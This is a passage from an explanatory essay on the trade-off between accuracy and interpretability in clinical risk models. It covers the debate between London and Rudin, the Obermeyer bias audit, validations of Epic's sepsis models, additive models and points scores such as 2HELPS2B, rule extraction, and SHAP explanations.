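2. Medical explanations are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and retinol in the hope of protection. The researchers stopped early because these people were getting more lung cancer, and dying more often, than those who took neither.
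3. Doctors' own judgement is opaque. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a trial, the doctor adjusts the treatment from experience, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust it differently. Nobody can inspect the associations in a doctor's head. Researchers can at least measure a computer model's errors and reduce them.
4. A less accurate model harms patients. It misses more people who are ill and sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests.

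London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, demonstrated accuracy and reliability should come before explanation. Unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

The number of deaths that result from choosing a less accurate model depends on the size of the accuracy gap and on how much treatment helps. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients will develop a condition, and two models raise the same number of alarms. One catches 80% of the cases and the other 78%, so a hospital using the second model misses ten more patients. If early treatment would save one in twenty of them, choosing the second model leads to one additional death for every 20,000 patients. If the models are equally accurate, the choice leads to no additional deaths.

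London objects to a blanket rule requiring interpretability, so the argument is closer to Rudin's position than it may seem. When an interpretable model performs equally well, London's fourth premise gives no reason to prefer the opaque one. London and Rudin disagree about models that are measurably better but harder to interpret, and about how common such models are.

London also wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks for which someone has tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Under this argument, developers should test the model on several data sets and find out where its accuracy breaks down. They should then compare it with current care in prospective trials that measure outcomes important to patients, and keep checking it after hospitals start to use it.

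London applies the same rule to the pneumonia models' rating of patients with asthma as low risk. The mistake would have been to use that rating to decide whom to send home, because nobody had tested it for that decision. London's rule offers less protection here than it seems to, because a direct test would have meant sending patients with asthma home to see what happened. Reading the learned rule about asthma exposed the problem without putting anyone at risk.

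### Explanation as a means to an end

McCoy, Brenna and Chen (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Believing in black boxes*. They find that the usual worries about unexplained models also apply to many proven treatments and to doctors' judgement. They argue that explanation matters only when it improves something else, such as performance or trust, and recommend putting the effort into better methods of testing. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this reasoning a consistency argument because it applies the same standards of evidence to models as to other medical interventions.

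If explanation is only a means to an end, whether it works is a factual question, and the answer may favour the formula in some cases. Catching the asthma rule was the kind of practical gain that would justify the effort. But this position rules out demanding explanations on principle, without evidence that they help.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current post-hoc explanations are unlikely to win doctors' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias, as supporters expect them to, when the decisions concern individual patients. They argue that thorough validation would protect patients better. For example, an explanation may report that a high creatinine level raised a patient's sepsis score. A doctor can easily think of a reason why it should, but the explanation doesn't show that the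 model used creatinine sensibly, and an equally plausible list of factors can accompany a wrong prediction.

Explanations may be more useful to the people who maintain a model. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations can help to audit and monitor systems and catch flaws and biases. Someone reviewing explanations for thousands of patients might notice that a model relies heavily on which ward took the blood sample, a pattern that nobody would see from a single patient's explanation.

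The case for preferring an ensemble to a formula has to depend on accuracy, because the weakness of post-hoc explanations, which Rudin also criticises, is no reason to prefer the ensemble. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit the doubts about the reliability of explanation and argue that medicine still needs it. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but no equally good case against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

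### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Doctors can reasonably trust a drug they can't explain if randomised trials have shown that it works. Most risk models have no such evidence. A model with a high AUROC but no trial is like a drug that improves a blood test result but may not help anyone live longer.

A patient with a headache can usually tell whether aspirin worked, but nobody can tell whether a predicted risk of 12% was right for one patient, because that patient either has the event or doesn't. Risk models therefore need formal testing more than some old drugs did.

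This testing is rare for models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) write in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that researchers have reported thousands of sepsis models, but relatively few studies have shown any effect on care. For the widely used model from Epic Systems, they know of only one study that suggests better outcomes. That study compared one hospital system before and after the alerts began, and found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis. But the study identified sepsis patients from billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis may record milder cases. That would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if nobody received better treatment.

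London answers this objection in the essay by calling for prospective trials of this kind. Most risk formulas also lack such trials, so the objection doesn't favor them. But it greatly reduces the number of models that London's argument supports today.

Another difference is that a drug's effect carries over to new hospitals better than a model's accuracy does. A drug acts on the body's chemistry, which varies little from place to place, whereas a model also learns local habits, such as when staff take blood and how they record vital signs. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* that the original Epic sepsis model's AUROC at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54, little better than guessing, to 0.72.

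Copying an alarm threshold from another hospital can also go wrong. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's newer model in four health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 100, had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. With Emory's threshold, the model would have missed many more sepsis cases at Michigan.

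The usual reply is that each hospital should test a model on its own patients and keep testing it. London adds that drugs have a milder version of the problem, because the patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trial. The reply is sound, but it takes a lot of work, because every hospital has to validate the model itself, whereas one good drug trial can inform doctors in thousands of hospitals. A small hospital without data analysts may do better with a public formula that many research groups have already tested, even if a well-tuned ensemble would predict better in principle.

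Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard make a different objection in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. A model helps patients only through what doctors and patients do with its output, and doctors may have good reasons to prefer one they can interpret. If they ignore or misread a more accurate model, it could do less good than a less accurate one they understand. Preferring accurate black boxes might itself be a lethal prejudice. A trial of the two models in real use could settle this because, unlike a comparison of AUROCs on stored records, its results would include the doctors' reactions.

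### How a readable formula can mislead

London also argues that readable formulas can mislead. Their coefficients describe associations, but people who can read them are tempted to treat them as causes. The invented formula from earlier gives a 60-year-old diabetic patient a risk of 25% with a systolic pressure of 140 and 18% with a pressure of 120. A doctor could easily tell the patient that a drug that lowers pressure by 20 points would cut the risk from 25% to 18%, but the formula doesn't show that.

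The formula doesn't support that promise. Its coefficient comes from comparing different people, and people with a blood pressure of 120 may also weigh less, eat better or have healthier kidneys. Lowering one person's blood pressure with a drug doesn't change those other things. The drug's effect could be smaller or larger than 7 percentage points, and measuring it requires a trial.

Some associations don't suggest a cause. London cites a model in which a negative cocaine test in a patient's record raises the predicted chance of readmission to hospital. Perhaps doctors order the test mainly for patients they are already worried about. A reader can see the association and still not know what to do for the patient.

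Users can make the same error with an ensemble and a post-hoc explanation, because a SHAP value also describes what the model associates with the outcome. Only a model that shows nothing but the predicted risk avoids this problem, and then nobody can notice an absurd association such as the asthma rule. Formula developers can make the error less likely by stating plainly that changing an input is not the same as treating the patient.

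London's second premise also raises a problem for people who audit formulas by reading them, because the medical knowledge they rely on may be wrong. When surgeons still believed in radical mastectomy, an auditor might have wrongly changed a formula that gave the larger operation no survival benefit. The doctors who rejected the asthma rule had better grounds, since they knew what treatment those patients had received.

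### Auditing a model by its results

People can also audit a model without reading it. They collect the scores the model gave to many patients and use records independent of the model to find out what happened to them. They then compare the outcomes of patients who had the same score but belong to different groups. If the score means the same thing for everyone, those outcomes should be similar.

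The best-known audit of this kind, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra help from nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. In the hospital system studied, the software automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score and referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who decided whether the programme would help.

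The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. They counted each patient's active chronic illnesses and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

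The researchers simulated how this affected access to the programme. They repeatedly swapped a White patient just above the cut-off for a Black patient just below it who had more illnesses, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the software put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the outcome the developers chose to predict. The score estimated how much a patient's care would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people's care costs more. It was well calibrated for cost, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs, partly because they had less access to care. In the sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses on average than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more.

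The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* reports that the analysis covered nearly 3.7 million patients and that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients. The company then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and illness. The new version reduced the excess by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, or 86% according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

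This is strong evidence that auditing a model's results can find a serious fault that reading its formula would probably miss. Every coefficient in a formula for predicting cost could be correct and medically plausible, and the scores would still favour White patients. A prominent statement from the company that the score predicted spending would have helped more than a readable formula, because a critic could then have asked whether spending was a fair measure of need.

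The case also shows a weakness in the rule of choosing the most accurate model. The score predicted cost accurately, as its developers intended, and a more accurate prediction of cost would have kept the bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the same programme and argues that when a model learns from a proxy, such as cost, extra variables can make it worse at finding the people in need. This is a particular concern for ensembles, because developers often give them every available variable.

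Auditing a model by its results has limits. Outsiders seldom get the data, and Obermeyer and colleagues stress how unusual it was to have a commercial algorithm's inputs, scores and eventual outcomes together. If they hadn't known what the score was built to predict, they could have shown the disparity but only guessed at its cause. Auditors also find only the differences they think to measure, usually after the model has already affected patients. Such an audit would also have missed the asthma problem.

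### The Epic Sepsis Model

Both sides of the argument cite the sepsis model that Epic Systems released in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, fitted with a method that kept the coefficients small unless the data strongly supported larger ones. The model had a simple structure, but Epic did not publish it. Hundreds of American hospitals used the software, which recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes. Epic's internal documents reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

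The first independent validation appeared three years later. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alarm threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis (67%). About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

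Of the 843 patients with sepsis that the model flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway, so those alarms were of little use. An alarm might have helped the other 183. That is one patient for every 38 alarms.

Epic disputed the findings. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the company as saying that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning required before use and that the threshold was low. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

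Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The model's use of antibiotic orders to predict sepsis was a more serious problem, because doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only the scores from before treatment began.

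In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, a gradient-boosted tree ensemble that each health system trains on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The ensemble's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old formula's was between 0.65 and 0.84. The ensemble did better at all four sites and at every threshold. When the researchers set each version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the ensemble's alarms were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the formula.

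The new version also has serious weaknesses. Wong, Currey and colleagues estimate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to catch one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of patients with sepsis developed it before the model could give a usable score. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues ran the ensemble silently on 198,494 visits and found an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. Fewer than half the alarms were correct, however high they set the threshold.

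The comparison between the two versions can't show that trees beat regression, because Epic changed several things at once. The ensemble was trained on local data, used a different definition of sepsis and corrected known faults in the old design. A logistic regression with the same improvements might have closed much of the gap, but neither study tested one. The ensemble was also live in the four health systems during the comparison, so its alarms may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This could have made it look more accurate than it was. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the effect was small, since the sepsis rate stayed close to its earlier level.

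Supporters of published formulas see the case as a warning about secrecy. If Epic had published its formula in 2018, outside researchers could have seen the antibiotic inputs and objected before hundreds of hospitals relied on the scores. They could also have tested the formula on their own patients without being Epic customers.

Supporters of validation point out that the model was a regression, the kind people recommend for its readability. Epic also says that administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs. The public learned of the model's faults because researchers compared its scores with patients' outcomes. An ensemble then replaced the formula and did better.

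The evidence for validation is stronger than the evidence for publication. Publication might have exposed the antibiotic problem sooner, but nobody could have worked out an AUROC of 0.63 from the coefficients alone. According to Fierce Healthcare's summary, an editorial published with the 2021 study warned that hospitals might face insurmountable barriers to testing more complex models. So far that hasn't happened with Epic's ensemble, which five health systems have tested by comparing its stored scores with patients' records.

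Those tests help patients only if hospitals act on the results. Many hospitals had adopted the original model without checking it on their own patients. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it.

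## Models that aim for both: additive models, points scores and explained ensembles

Epic's second sepsis model is more accurate than its first but much harder to interpret. Some researchers think hospitals seldom have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, and they have tried several ways to get both. Some let the effect of each variable in a formula follow a curve instead of a straight line, and others use a computer to search for the best possible points score. A third approach reduces a large ensemble to a few rules. A fourth keeps the ensemble and attaches an explanation to each prediction, which leaves the model itself as opaque as before.

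### One curve per variable

In a plain logistic regression, the log-odds rise or fall in a straight line with each measurement. A generalised additive model learns a curve for each measurement instead:

log-odds = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

The contributions still add up, so a reader can see what the model does with age in one graph. Caruana and colleagues used a version called GA2M, which also allows a few terms that depend on two variables. A reader can view each of these terms as a coloured grid. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used program from Microsoft, fits the same kind of model. It works like ordinary gradient boosting with one restriction.

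1. The algorithm boosts as usual, but each small tree may ask about only one variable. It fits a tree for the first variable, then one for the second, and so on. After the last variable it returns to the first, for many rounds.
2. It adds up all the trees that share a variable. Suppose one tree adds 0.2 for patients aged 50 or over and subtracts 0.4 for younger ones, and a later tree adds 0.3 from age 65 and subtracts 0.1 below it. Together they subtract 0.5 below 50, add 0.1 from 50 to 64 and add 0.5 from 65. With hundreds of trees, the steps become a detailed curve.
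3. It checks which pairs of variables would best explain the errors that remain, and adds terms for the top few.
4. It shifts each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero.

The restriction in the first step makes the result readable. In an ordinary ensemble, a single tree may split on age, diabetes and blood pressure in turn, so nobody can isolate age's contribution to the prediction.

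Caruana and colleagues tested the method on the pneumonia records from the 1990s and on a much larger set from one hospital. The second set had 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 from the following year for testing, and 3,956 variables. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
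| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M, with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

On readmission, GA2M matched the boosted trees, and its single-variable curves accounted for nearly all of its gain over logistic regression. The pneumonia results are too close to rank the methods with confidence, since the test set contained fewer than 500 deaths. Logistic regression also had help on pneumonia, because doctors on the original project had divided each continuous measurement into sensible ranges, including ten age groups. When Caruana and colleagues gave GA2M the same ranges, its AUROC fell by about 0.01, so most of its small lead came from using curves finer than the doctors' ranges.

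These results showed that a model with a separate, visible curve for every variable could perform about as well as the ensembles of the time. They are more than a decade old, and boosting programs have improved since.

### Reading and editing the pneumonia curves

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, one for each of the 46 variables and ten for pairs of variables. Its age curve is flat up to 50, changes from lowering the risk to raising it at about 70, and climbs steeply until the mid-80s. Other things being equal, an 86-year-old's predicted log-odds of death are about 0.6 higher than a 50-year-old's, which makes the odds about 1.8 times as high.

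Caruana and colleagues found problems in the data by examining some of the curves. The records gave a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients and contained no value between 40 and 120, apparently because staff considered rates in that range normal and did not record them. The model therefore has no evidence about a heart rate of 75, and its prediction would be unsupported if a hospital entered that rate. The AUROC could not reveal this, because the test patients' records had the same gap.

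The curve for asthma showed lower risk because patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues proposed that an expert could either delete the curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged. An expert can't make these edits to an ordinary ensemble, where asthma may appear in many trees alongside other variables. Nobody tested the repaired pneumonia model.

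Such a test would have been hard to interpret, because editing a curve can make calibration look worse. Suppose the asthma term is −0.3 and 8% of the patients with asthma died. If an expert changes the term to +0.3, the predicted risk for a typical patient in this group rises to about 14%, well above the observed death rate. The edit may still be right, since treatment that the model is supposed to help allocate kept deaths low, but the records can't show whether it is.

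The expert also has to find every term with the same fault. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause.

### Points scores found by searching

A points score is a risk formula with small whole-number coefficients, so that a doctor can add it up without a computer. Developers have usually made one by fitting a logistic regression and rounding the coefficients, which can seriously distort the formula. For example, if five variables each have a coefficient of 0.4, all five round to zero and drop out of the score.

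RiskSLIM, a method developed by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, searches among whole-number scores directly. It looks for the coefficients w that minimise the average, over all training patients, of

log(1 + e^(−y × s)), where s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here y is +1 for a patient who had the event and −1 for one who did not, and s is the patient's score. Ordinary logistic regression minimises the same quantity, but RiskSLIM also requires every coefficient to be a whole number in a set range and allows only a few to be non-zero. The search is hard because, with 24 variables, there are more than eight trillion ways to pick six and give each a non-zero whole number between −10 and 10.

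Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM with exactly those limits. Seizures in very ill patients often cause no visible movement, so doctors look for them by recording the brain's electrical activity (EEG), sometimes for days. The researchers had 5,427 recordings from three American hospitals, with the findings that trained readers had noted in each. Their score, 2HELPS2B, gives:

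- 2 points for brief bursts of rhythmic discharges
- 1 point for certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both
- 1 point for isolated epileptic-type spikes
- 1 point for any repeating pattern faster than two per second
- 1 point for extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern
- 1 point for a previous seizure.

The chance of a seizure is 5% at 0 points, 12% at 1, 27% at 2, 50% at 3, 73% at 4 and 88% at 5. These percentages come from one equation, log-odds = points − 3, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A patient with a previous seizure and isolated spikes has 2 points and a 27% risk.

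In five-fold cross-validation, the score had an AUROC of 0.819 and an average calibration error of 2.7 percentage points. A conventional regression under the same limits ranked patients equally well (AUROC 0.821), but its calibration error was 8.9 points. The direct search therefore made the predicted risks much more accurate without improving the ranking. When Struck and colleagues removed the limits, a regression with 21 variables reached an AUROC of 0.837, about 0.02 higher than the score that fits on a card, with a calibration error of 2.0 points.

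The score then held up fairly well on other patients. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, applied it to 2,111 patients at five American centres and one in Brussels. The AUROC was 0.804 and the calibration error 4.0 points. Seizures were somewhat more common than the score predicted, at 15% for patients with 1 point and 34% for those with 2. Patients with 0 points after the first hour had about a 3% chance of a seizure within three days. The researchers concluded that one hour of recording was enough for these patients, and recommended 12 hours for those with 1 point and at least 24 for the rest. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, examined 670 routine recordings in Taiwan. Seizures were most frequent in patients with brief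 rhythmic discharges, which earn 2 points, and in those whose recording had captured a seizure.

Two other programs produce similar scores with less computation. FasterRisk, also from Rudin's group, first finds several good regressions with ordinary decimal coefficients. It then multiplies the coefficients of each regression by various factors before rounding them. Multiplying the five coefficients of 0.4 by 2.5 turns each into 1 point, and dividing the total by 2.5 recovers the log-odds. AutoScore, from researchers in Singapore, uses a random forest to rank the variables, divides the best ones into ranges and rounds the coefficients of a logistic regression. The hospital doesn't need to run the forest to score a patient.

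### Boiling an ensemble down to rules

A developer can fit a tree ensemble and keep only its most useful parts. Every path through a tree is a rule, such as "if the patient is over 65 and diabetic, add 0.4", and the ensemble's prediction is the sum of the rules that apply. Liu and colleagues search for the set of rules and weights that best predicts the outcome within a limit on the number of rules. Their method can also shorten a rule by dropping its last conditions, which earlier methods could not do.

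For the household-income survey, ten rules accounted for 50% of the variation in income, close to the full ensemble's 55% and well above the small tree's 28%. In a second example, using wind data, accuracy rose quickly up to 16 rules and barely improved after that. Neither example is medical, and both predict an amount rather than whether an event occurs.

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, tested this kind of compression mainly on medical data and added a method called the residual pattern tree ensemble. The program first prepares a limited list of simple conditions on one or two variables. It then grows a few small trees, with each variable allowed in only one tree. Finally, it discards the trees' numerical outputs and fits one logistic regression to the groups into which the trees sort patients. The regression drops any group that adds little.

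Under the strict rule, a reader can see how the trees use age by looking at only one of them. The three-tree model described earlier would break this rule because diabetes appears in two of its trees, once with age and once with blood pressure. The new method would have to put all three variables in one tree or drop one of the interactions.

Krishnamoorthy compared six methods on 12 public data sets and counted the conditions a reviewer would have to read to check the whole model.

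| Method | Average AUROC | Average number of conditions to read |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.853 | 13,597 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.838 | 1,773 |
| Random forest | 0.837 | 8,759 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.836 | 3,244 |
| RuleFit (rules from an ensemble) | 0.831 | 78 |
| Residual pattern tree ensemble | 0.830 | 72 |

The new method's AUROC was on average only 0.008 lower than XGBoost's, but it was lower on 11 of the 12 data sets and tied on the other. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model, was the most accurate method.

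The data sets don't support much confidence in these averages. Half of them had 200 cases or fewer, one described crabs, and one was an artificial puzzle. On the records of 88 patients leaving surgery, all six methods did worse than guessing. The count of conditions also makes additive models look harder to read than they are. On a breast cancer data set with 30 variables, the explainable boosting machine has 12,593 conditions because the count includes every small step in every curve. A reviewer would instead look at 30 graphs and some grids for pairs of variables. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the count measures a reviewer's workload, not how hard each condition is to understand.

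A model can also be made of readable pieces and still be hard to follow. In *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) built a network that compares each patient with typical patterns, such as moderately raised bilirubin without an enlarged liver. On a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity, it scored slightly higher than XGBoost on records of 312 people with cirrhosis (0.689 against 0.684) and slightly lower on 768 records from a diabetes data set (0.737 against 0.745).

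The network calculates similarity with internal numbers that a reader cannot follow. In the published example, the second most similar pattern required a liver of normal size, cholesterol above 667 and copper above 103. The patient had an enlarged liver, cholesterol of 370 and copper of 42, and met only one of the pattern's four conditions. Reading the patterns is still worthwhile because it exposes a mistake in the set-up. Five of the 14 cirrhosis patterns use the number of days the study followed the patient. That count stopped when the patient died, so a doctor could not know it when making a prediction.

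### Rules written by a language model

In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write the prediction rules as a short computer program. The language model first lists medically sensible thresholds, then uses them and a statistical summary of the training data to write a first set of rules. The system runs the rules on patients with known outcomes and reports the errors, and the language model makes a small change. After several rounds, the system picks the version that did best on separate validation patients. The finished rules run without the language model, so it receives no data on the patients whose risk the hospital wants to know.

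In an example from intensive care records, the first version identified about 95% of the patients with the outcome but correctly ruled it out in only about 15% of the others. The system chose the ninth revision. It saved every version with the reasons for each change, so an auditor could trace when and why a threshold changed.

The rules were clearly less accurate than ensembles when there was plenty of data. All the test sets had equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, so guessing would be right half the time. With 3,000 training patients, the rules were right for 70.5% of the intensive care patients and XGBoost for 75.2%. In predicting depression from blood chemistry in UK Biobank, a large British health study, the rules were right 56.1% of the time and LightGBM 68.8%. The explainable boosting machine, which a person can also read, was right 65.2% of the time.

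The method did better with very little data. When Xu and colleagues trained on only ten intensive-care patients, the rules were 64.1% accurate, compared with 58.2% for the best of ten other methods. The language model's medical knowledge presumably made up for the lack of data. This might be useful to a hospital for a rare disease, though it would still need more patients to test the rules.

The researchers also report that the rules did best on the depression task with small samples, but they measured this with F1, which combines the share of flagged patients who have the condition with the share of cases that are correctly flagged. A program that flagged everybody in these test sets would score 0.667, as the researchers note when LightGBM did so. In the same comparison, which varied the number of training patients, their rules never scored above 0.623 on depression. The rules also give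 only a yes or a no, so nobody can calculate an AUROC or check calibration, and a doctor can't use them with a guideline that recommends treatment above a 10% risk.

### Explaining an ensemble with SHAP

SHAP explains an ensemble's predictions without changing the ensemble. It uses a method from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for fairly dividing a team's winnings when the players' contributions overlap. SHAP treats the variables as the players and divides among them the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction for a comparison group.

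Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when only the variables in the set S are known. With n variables, the Shapley value of variable i is

φᵢ = the sum, over every set S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of variables in S. This amounts to revealing the patient's variables one at a time, noting how much the prediction moves when variable i appears, and averaging over every possible order.

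Two variables are enough to show the calculation. In the three-tree model described earlier, patients aged 60 get these log-odds:

| | Pressure 135 or over | Pressure below 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| No diabetes | −2.2 | −2.6 |

Suppose the comparison group has equal numbers of patients in the four cells, so the average is −1.95. A patient with diabetes and a blood pressure of 140 has a value of −1.1. If diabetes is added first, the average for patients with diabetes is −1.5, a rise of 0.45. Adding blood pressure then raises it by another 0.40, to −1.1. If blood pressure is added first, the average for patients with high blood pressure is −1.65, a rise of 0.30, and diabetes then adds 0.55. Averaged over the two orders, diabetes contributes 0.50 and blood pressure 0.35.

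These two values add up to 0.85, the gap between −1.95 and −1.1. SHAP values add up in this way for every patient. Two variables with identical effects get equal shares, and a variable that never changes v gets zero. If a model sums several trees, each variable's SHAP value is the sum of its values for the separate trees. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total has all these properties.

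The number of sets doubles with each added variable, so checking every set of eCARTv5's 97 variables would be impossible in practice. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree ensembles, uses the structure of the trees to calculate the values quickly.

Software can also show the shares as percentage points. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 15% risk in a group that averages 10%. Age might add 2 points, blood pressure add 4, and current medication subtract 1.

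### What a SHAP value leaves out

A SHAP value depends on the comparison group as well as on the patient. If the group in the example consisted only of people with diabetes, diabetes would have a SHAP value of 0 and blood pressure 0.40, although the patient and the model are the same. Two hospitals with different comparison groups could therefore show different explanations for identical predictions. Padmanabhan and colleagues also warn against using SHAP to compare individual patients from different subgroups.

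Correlated variables cause a harder problem. Suppose that, of 100 patients in the comparison group, 40 have both diabetes and high blood pressure, 40 have neither, ten have only diabetes and ten have only high blood pressure. To find the average prediction when only diabetes is known, the software has to fill in the blood pressure. If it uses values from all patients, diabetes gets a contribution of 0.470 and blood pressure 0.320. If it uses values only from patients with diabetes, the contributions are 0.425 and 0.365.

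Both calculations are correct, and neither is clearly better. The one that draws on everyone includes combinations that few real patients have, and an ensemble may give odd predictions for these because its training data included few of them. The one that draws on similar patients can give a share to a variable the model never uses, because that variable is correlated with one the model does use. The two answers are close here, but they can differ widely when a model includes several measurements of the same thing, such as two blood tests of kidney function.

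Different explanation methods can also disagree. LIME, another common method, makes slightly altered copies of a patient and fits a simple model to the ensemble's predictions for them. In the example, every pressure of 135 or over gives the same prediction. If LIME altered the patient's pressure of 140 by only two or three points, it would find that pressure made no difference, while SHAP gives it 0.35. The methods measure different things, but a doctor who sees only one result might not know what it measures. Xu and colleagues cite this sensitivity to the choice of method as a reason to write the rules out instead.

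Critics also object that SHAP describes the model and gives no direct information about the patient's body. If an ensemble had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, SHAP would correctly show that asthma lowered the prediction, and someone reading that for one patient might mistake it for medical information. This is partly why Ghassemi and colleagues doubt explanations for individual patients.

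Defenders of explained ensembles can also use the asthma example. A doctor looking at a plot of SHAP values for all the pneumonia patients could notice that asthma repeatedly lowered the predicted risk. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite the example as a reason for hospitals to use explanation tools. They also warn that explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision threshold, so there is a stronger argument for using them to check a model before release than for showing them at the bedside.

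Rudin's objection is more fundamental. A perfect explanation would make the ensemble unnecessary, and if an explanation agrees with the ensemble only sometimes, a doctor can't tell when to believe it. This objection works well against a simple model that imitates an ensemble, but less well against SHAP, whose values always add up to the ensemble's actual prediction but don't provide a model to use on the next patient. In the example, diabetes gets 0.50 for a patient with high blood pressure and 0.40 for one with low blood pressure. A doctor can't tell from either number how diabetes would affect a third patient's risk.

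A defender can accept this and still argue that a partial account is better than none when the ensemble is clearly more accurate than any readable model. Rudin would answer that such cases are rare for tabular data. They then disagree about how often an ensemble has a real advantage, which accuracy comparisons can measure.

### When a readable model is too long to read

Additive models can also be too large to review in full. A doctor could look through the pneumonia model's 56 graphs in an afternoon, but the readmission model has 4,456 terms. For models that large, Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms for each patient and showing those that raise the risk most. They estimate that fewer than 100 usually matter for any one patient.

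A short list of terms can leave out much of what drives a prediction. In their own example, a patient had a predicted readmission risk of 93%, but the six largest terms added only about 1.5 to the log-odds, less than a third of the difference between this patient and the average one. Hundreds of smaller terms could have made up the rest.

Four of those six terms were counts of hospital stays in the past three months, six months, twelve months and ever. They overlap, since a stay last month appears in all four. Together they multiplied the patient's odds by about three, but a doctor would have to find all four curves and add them up to see that. Correlated variables therefore make this model hard to interpret too, even though all its curves are visible.

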